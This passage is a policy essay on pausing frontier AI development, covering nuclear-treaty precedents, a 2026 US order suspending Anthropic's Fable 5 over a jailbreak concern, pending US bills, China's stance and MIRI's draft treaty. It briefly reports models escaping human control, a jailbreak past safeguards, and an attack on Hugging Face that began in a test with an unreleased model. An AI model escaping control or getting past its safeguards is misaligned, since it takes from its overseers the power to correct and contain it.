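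The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that goes to verification. At the price MIRI gives for H100 chips, the 100,000 in a single large data centre would cost about $3.1 billion, roughly seven times the agency's annual budget. The cost of inspectors is therefore unlikely to prevent an AI agreement.

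In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Four acquired them outside the NPT's list of five:

- Israel, which never joined the treaty, probably had its first weapons by the late 1960s but has never confirmed it.
- India, which never joined either, tested a device in 1974.
- Pakistan, another country that stayed out, tested its first weapons in 1998.
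- North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American promises of protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. But the record shows that most countries can refrain from building a powerful weapon for more than half a century.

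The nuclear comparison also shows how inspections can fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres would also miss undeclared ones. MIRI's challenge inspections should help, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that countries have tended not to request them when the suspected country has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

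The United States and the Soviet Union also reduced their own arsenals. Under the INF Treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and that year they signed START, which limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. These agreements were between enemies and used intrusive inspections, which supports Bourgon's view that countries don't need to trust each other first. But the INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

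Even if pausing superintelligence is easier than controlling nuclear weapons, that may not be enough. The NPT can count as a success even though four more countries have the bomb, because nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. If Bourgon and his colleagues are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI agreement with the same record would be a failure. But an AI agreement would not have to last as long. Bourgon does not think one could work for 50 years, because training methods will keep improving. He calls it a stopgap that might hold back frontier AI development for 10 or 20 years while people solve the other problems.

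### Other technologies that people have restrained

Bourgon's other main example is genetic engineering of the human germline, which makes changes that children inherit. He said that tens of thousands of people could do this work alone, yet a strong taboo holds nearly all of them back. When someone breaks it, colleagues shun them and funders withdraw. He uses this example to answer the fear that a pause would require a police state, arguing that a shared belief in the danger could replace some surveillance.

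The taboo on human germline editing is backed by law. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Germline editing also offers little profit and no obvious advantage to a country that gets ahead, so scientists give up much less by respecting the taboo than AI companies would by pausing.

Bourgon described the taboo as one around recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but scientists paused only some of that work, and only temporarily. Leading scientists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments in 1974, agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and then resumed. Drug companies now use the technique to make insulin. The 1974 pause is a better precedent for a temporary pause than germline engineering is, and it counts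 against the fear that any pause will become permanent. However, the scientists had an easier task because they could use special laboratories and weakened bacteria to contain the risks they were worried about.

Scher also discusses the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He notes that the market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Sales and share values aren't directly comparable, but Nvidia also sold about $130 billion of products in its 2025 financial year, so an AI agreement would threaten much larger commercial interests.

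Nuclear power did have large commercial interests behind it, and governments slowed it anyway. Greenberg raised this example, and Bourgon agreed that it showed restraint was possible but called the outcome a tragedy. He thought the risks were real, but that public fear far exceeded them and led people to give up a huge benefit without good reason. Germany, for example, closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Countries limited nuclear power through their own laws, without a treaty. But they could burn coal or gas instead, and they did not fear that a rival would use reactors to gain a decisive advantage.

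## Whether governments would act

Much like a company, a government that fears a rival would give up its lead and gain little time by stopping alone. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is consistent with the first estimate.

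A lone pause could still delay a dangerous system by more than the length of the lead, because Chinese developers might slow down once they had nobody to copy. Let

- *A* be the American lead in months,
- *M* be the months of work, at the American pace, between today's best models and a dangerous one, and
- *s* be the speed of Chinese developers after the United States stops, as a fraction of the American pace.

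If the Americans stay stopped, the dangerous system arrives later by

(*A* + *M*) ÷ *s* − *M*

months. Suppose the lead is six months and the danger is two years away. The delay is six months if Chinese developers match the American pace, and 16 months if they manage three-quarters of it. They have far fewer chips, so the slower speed is plausible. But the first dangerous system would then be Chinese, and few American politicians would call that a success. Bourgon's plan therefore needs both governments to restrain their own companies and to reach an agreement with each other.

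### Eighteen days without Fable

The American government has already shown that it can cut off access to a frontier model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on hacking and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

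Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

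The government's concern had some basis. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. An easy way around those safeguards would have been a security problem, but nobody has shown publicly that the one at issue was easy or powerful enough to matter.

The Commerce Department relied on export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that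 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department did not explain how a rule about those users justified excluding every foreigner.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The same doubt applies to the bureau's November rule on renting chips. In 2016 the bureau also said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

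The government could reply that a foreign company might send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority plausible on its face. But he notes that in January the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access.

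The restriction ended in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look harder for security risks, work with officials on security for these and future models, and report malicious use, according to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

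Some campaigners for a pause were delighted by the order. The podcast host Liron Shapira called it "a clown show" in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, but he valued the precedent because people could no longer call it unimaginable for a government to stop an AI company. He is right about the precedent. Officials used an existing law, the company obeyed the same day although it thought they were mistaken, and the model stayed offline for 18 days.

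The order kept foreign employees away from two models but otherwise left Anthropic free to train the next one. Bourgon wants nearly the opposite, a stop to new development while people keep using existing models. The order also worked only because Anthropic runs Fable on its own servers. If the company had published the weights, nobody could have recalled the copies. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good argument against using them on software, and MIRI wants chips controlled for the same reason.

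### What Congress might allow

Anthropic said in its statement that it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Several members of Congress have proposed such a process. To enable a pause, their bills would need to let the government stop or slow the development of models as well as their release.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR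 Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how early the government could intervene.

| Proposal | Power over release | Power over development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
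| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | Mostly indirect, through the threat of refusal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government could block models before internal or external use | Emergency halts, and limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government could order a shutdown | Could slow or stop systems already on offer to customers |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Permanent ban on deploying superintelligence | Permanent ban on developing it |

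If a government controls only the release of AI models, much of the danger that Bourgon describes remains. A company that cannot sell a model has less reason to train it, but may still want it for its own research, and the model could escape control inside the company. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally.

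The SAFE AI Act would also come closest to authorising a pause. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so this wording could support a training cap like MIRI's. Hashim adds that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research by requiring meaningful human oversight.

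However, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the limits would begin in the second half of 2028, after the date by which Jurkovic thinks there is an even chance of superintelligence. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to order emergency halts. That power could stop a company in a crisis, but it would be an awkward basis for a pause lasting years.

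The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership of the House in January, introduced it in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured tests. As written, it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside such a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

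The plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to MIRI's aim. Their summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, a lower threshold than Bourgon's. Amodei wants less than a ban but would also intervene before a model is finished. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals of 30 November, including mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar said in reply that laws are better than blog posts.

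Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This makes some AI law more likely than it was in the summer. But if President Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if Democrats were united, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

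### Self-policing, with exceptions

Trump's declared policy is to rely on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. On 2 June he signed an executive order asking them to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before sharing them with other partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took Fable offline. Soon afterwards the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners.

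In September the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace, and Trump answered that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". At the end of that month six companies signed a one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says its controls include internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and reviews by each company's board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes Trump calling the standards "morally binding" and praising the companies' "self-policing". His new Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads with other officials, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

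Companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests, because they know what happened to Fable. Hashim describes the MONITOR Act's licensing system as formalising what the administration already does. But the administration's interventions have focused on who may use a finished model and how companies check it. It has shown no sign of wanting to slow training, and the accord sets no limit on pace.

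In July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded watchdog, which would be a lighter form of intervention than government licensing. American stockbrokers already fund a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel firms. It has that power because federal law requires most brokers to belong and a government agency supervises it. An AI watchdog with similar backing could pay its inspectors far more than an international agency does, and could perhaps update its tests faster than Congress updates laws. Unless the law required membership, a developer that disliked a decision could leave. Even with mandatory membership, the watchdog would have no authority over companies in China.

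### Beijing's position

China's government has also moved towards regulation. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, its economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China can usually impose such rules on its companies faster than the United States can. But a safety standard is not a limit on training, and the announcement included no promise to slow down.

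An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, was more surprising. It discussed the practical difficulty of governing AI worldwide, and warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese officials can therefore discuss Bourgon's central fear without breaking with the Party. But the essay doesn't show that China's leaders share the fear or would give up anything because of it.

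China also lacks an obvious counterpart for American safety officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists seven ministries and agencies with a stake in AI safety, besides the army and newer technical networks, but finds no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. American agencies are competing for the same role at home. The two governments will struggle to agree on what counts as a dangerous test result when neither has settled who tests its own models.

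Earlier U.S.-China talks on AI safety made little progress. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes complaints that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials to a previous meeting, which did not seriously address frontier risks. A few months later, the United States held an international meeting of AI safety institutes without inviting China. After Trump returned to office, chip controls dominated the discussions.

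Trump and President Xi Jinping reopened the subject at their Beijing summit in 2026, and the two countries then agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged officials to raise loss of control at a session planned for September, but warned against expecting a treaty. In July a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet, and suggested that each country make its own progress on safety in parallel. Parallel progress would be useful, but it would not solve Bourgon's problem, because neither country's restraint would depend on the other's.

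### Ways to an agreement

Bourgon told Lusa that governments should start discussing serious proposals early. MIRI has a staged plan that starts small. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would start tracking its own chips and research, and both would work on verification. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training, jointly test ways to verify them and turn the result into a binding agreement that other countries could join.

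Even people who oppose a treaty could accept much of the early part of MIRI's plan. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns American negotiators against binding commitments but praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which resembles the plan's second stage. Opponents would stop supporting the plan before its third stage. The plan has no dates, and the Asia Society expects even a looser, layered arrangement to take at least one to two years. If Jurkovic's timeline is right, negotiators could still be setting up communication channels when limits are already needed.

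The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would let developers publish their methods, would need a similar agreement. Some governments might find the plan easier to accept than MIRI's research ban. But they would have to trust the inspectors more, because the latest methods would be public and only monitoring would stop people from using them.

The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect an "AI Chernobyl", an incident that kills people and frightens the leaders of the United States and China into a deal. Their company, Gladstone AI, published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, in 2024. They have since interviewed arms control negotiators, and told Shapira that a treaty is not a plausible solution. Jeremie's main reason is that the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds vote. In his example of an AI Chernobyl, 93 million people lose power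 for a month and two million die. Trump would then deal directly with Xi and want assurance that China had stopped, but Jeremie says the United States doesn't yet have the technology to check this with confidence. The brothers want the country to prepare enforcement tools before the crisis comes.

A deal between leaders would not need the Senate's approval, but a later president could abandon it just as easily. President Obama made the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme without a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A deal made in a panic might also be narrow. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on warning other countries about nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to stop building reactors.

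The Hugging Face attack suggests how much a smaller incident can do. Over the next five months, it helped to produce several bills, and employees and executives of the leading companies called for a slower pace. The government's main response was the voluntary accord. More damage would presumably bring a stronger reaction, but the Harrises' plan depends on a disaster that is bad enough to change minds but still leaves people in control. Bourgon doubts that anyone can count on such a warning. The two approaches are fairly compatible, however, since the tools the Harrises want ready for a crisis are largely the ones MIRI wants for its agreement.

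### Handing governments this power

The Fable order is also the best evidence for people who fear how governments would use a power to pause. Prakash Narayanan, who appeared with Shapira on the same livestream, called it "a little bit of a small tyranny" and repeated a common complaint that such unstructured regulation looks selective and vengeful. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

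None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but a law could make it harder to use such orders as punishment. It could set the same threshold for every company, require officials to publish their reasons and let a court review the decision quickly. A training cap would leave less room for favouritism, because officials would count operations rather than judge whether a jailbreak is serious. But a favoured company could still get special treatment through exemptions or changes to the cap. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and define a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived.

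How much surveillance a pause would require depends on which parts of MIRI's plan a government adopts. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors could monitor the largest data centres without watching ordinary people. Searching for small hidden clusters would be more intrusive, and banning research would require governments to monitor individual scientists' work. A government could leave out the research ban to protect scientists' freedom, but its pause would then lose its effect sooner as AI methods improved.

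The most influential objection in Washington is that a pause would give up America's lead. Amodei makes it too, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause or an agreement that only one side keeps. An agreement that both sides kept would preserve the lead, which would suit the United States better than China. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for something in return, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of existing models.

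Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey the rules because American courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this expected cheating to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles.

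History partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in the world. But that convention, unlike the INF Treaty, had no inspections, so the precedent counts against an AI agreement without strong verification more than it counts against any agreement at all. Dodge and Hochberg also treat China's interest in arms control as a sign of bad faith, and by that standard China could never show good faith by negotiating.

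### States that refuse

If the United States and China agreed, they would still have to deal with other countries. MIRI's draft requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, though it does not require them to enforce it themselves. The easiest measure would be to withhold chips, because a country outside the agreement would have few other places to buy them. This is largely why a deal between two governments could come close to a global one, at least until other countries could make advanced chips or train dangerous models on the chips they already had.

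A government suspected of breaking the rules would have five days to answer an inquiry. The agreement's council would at first consist of the United States and China. If it confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Five days is quick for diplomacy, but in that time 100,000 H100s could carry out about 17 times the banned amount of training, at the rate in the earlier examples. Inspectors would therefore need the power to switch off chips before the dispute was settled.

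A country that wanted to leave MIRI's proposed treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the other members could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. The rule is meant to prevent a country from doing what North Korea did when it left the nuclear treaty with its weapons programme intact. It would be hard to apply to the United States or China, because neither would willingly let foreigners dismantle its data centres after it decided to leave.

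The draft permits force as a last resort. If there is credible evidence that a country or group is trying to build superintelligence, members may restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas or go to the UN Security Council. If that fails, or in an emergency, they may launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They must explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stops, and the council must review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

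This provision alarms people for good reason. A government could use a false or exaggerated claim about superintelligence as a pretext for war, as the United States used mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Evidence would also be harder to judge than in a nuclear case, because a building full of chips looks much the same whatever the chips are training. The threat is least credible against China and the United States, where it matters most, because bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war. Either country could also block a finding against itself, since the council decides unanimously.

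MIRI replies that states which understood the danger might attack even without an agreement, and that an agreement would give them rules and alternatives to force. Governments have bombed nuclear facilities without a treaty allowing it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's plant at Fordow in 2025. The Iraqi case also shows the limits of force, because Saddam Hussein responded by expanding his secret enrichment programme, part of the weapons work that inspectors later missed.

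Jeremie Harris disagrees with Yudkowsky about discussing such attacks in public, and told Shapira that "certain things don't have to be said". Governments can keep military options without advertising them, and a draft that mentions bombing gives its opponents an easy objection. The case for writing the rule down is that a country tempted to cheat should know the consequences in advance. Sanctions would probably be enough against a small state that depends on imported chips. But the agreement would restrain the United States or China only if each government believed that breaking it would endanger its own people as well.
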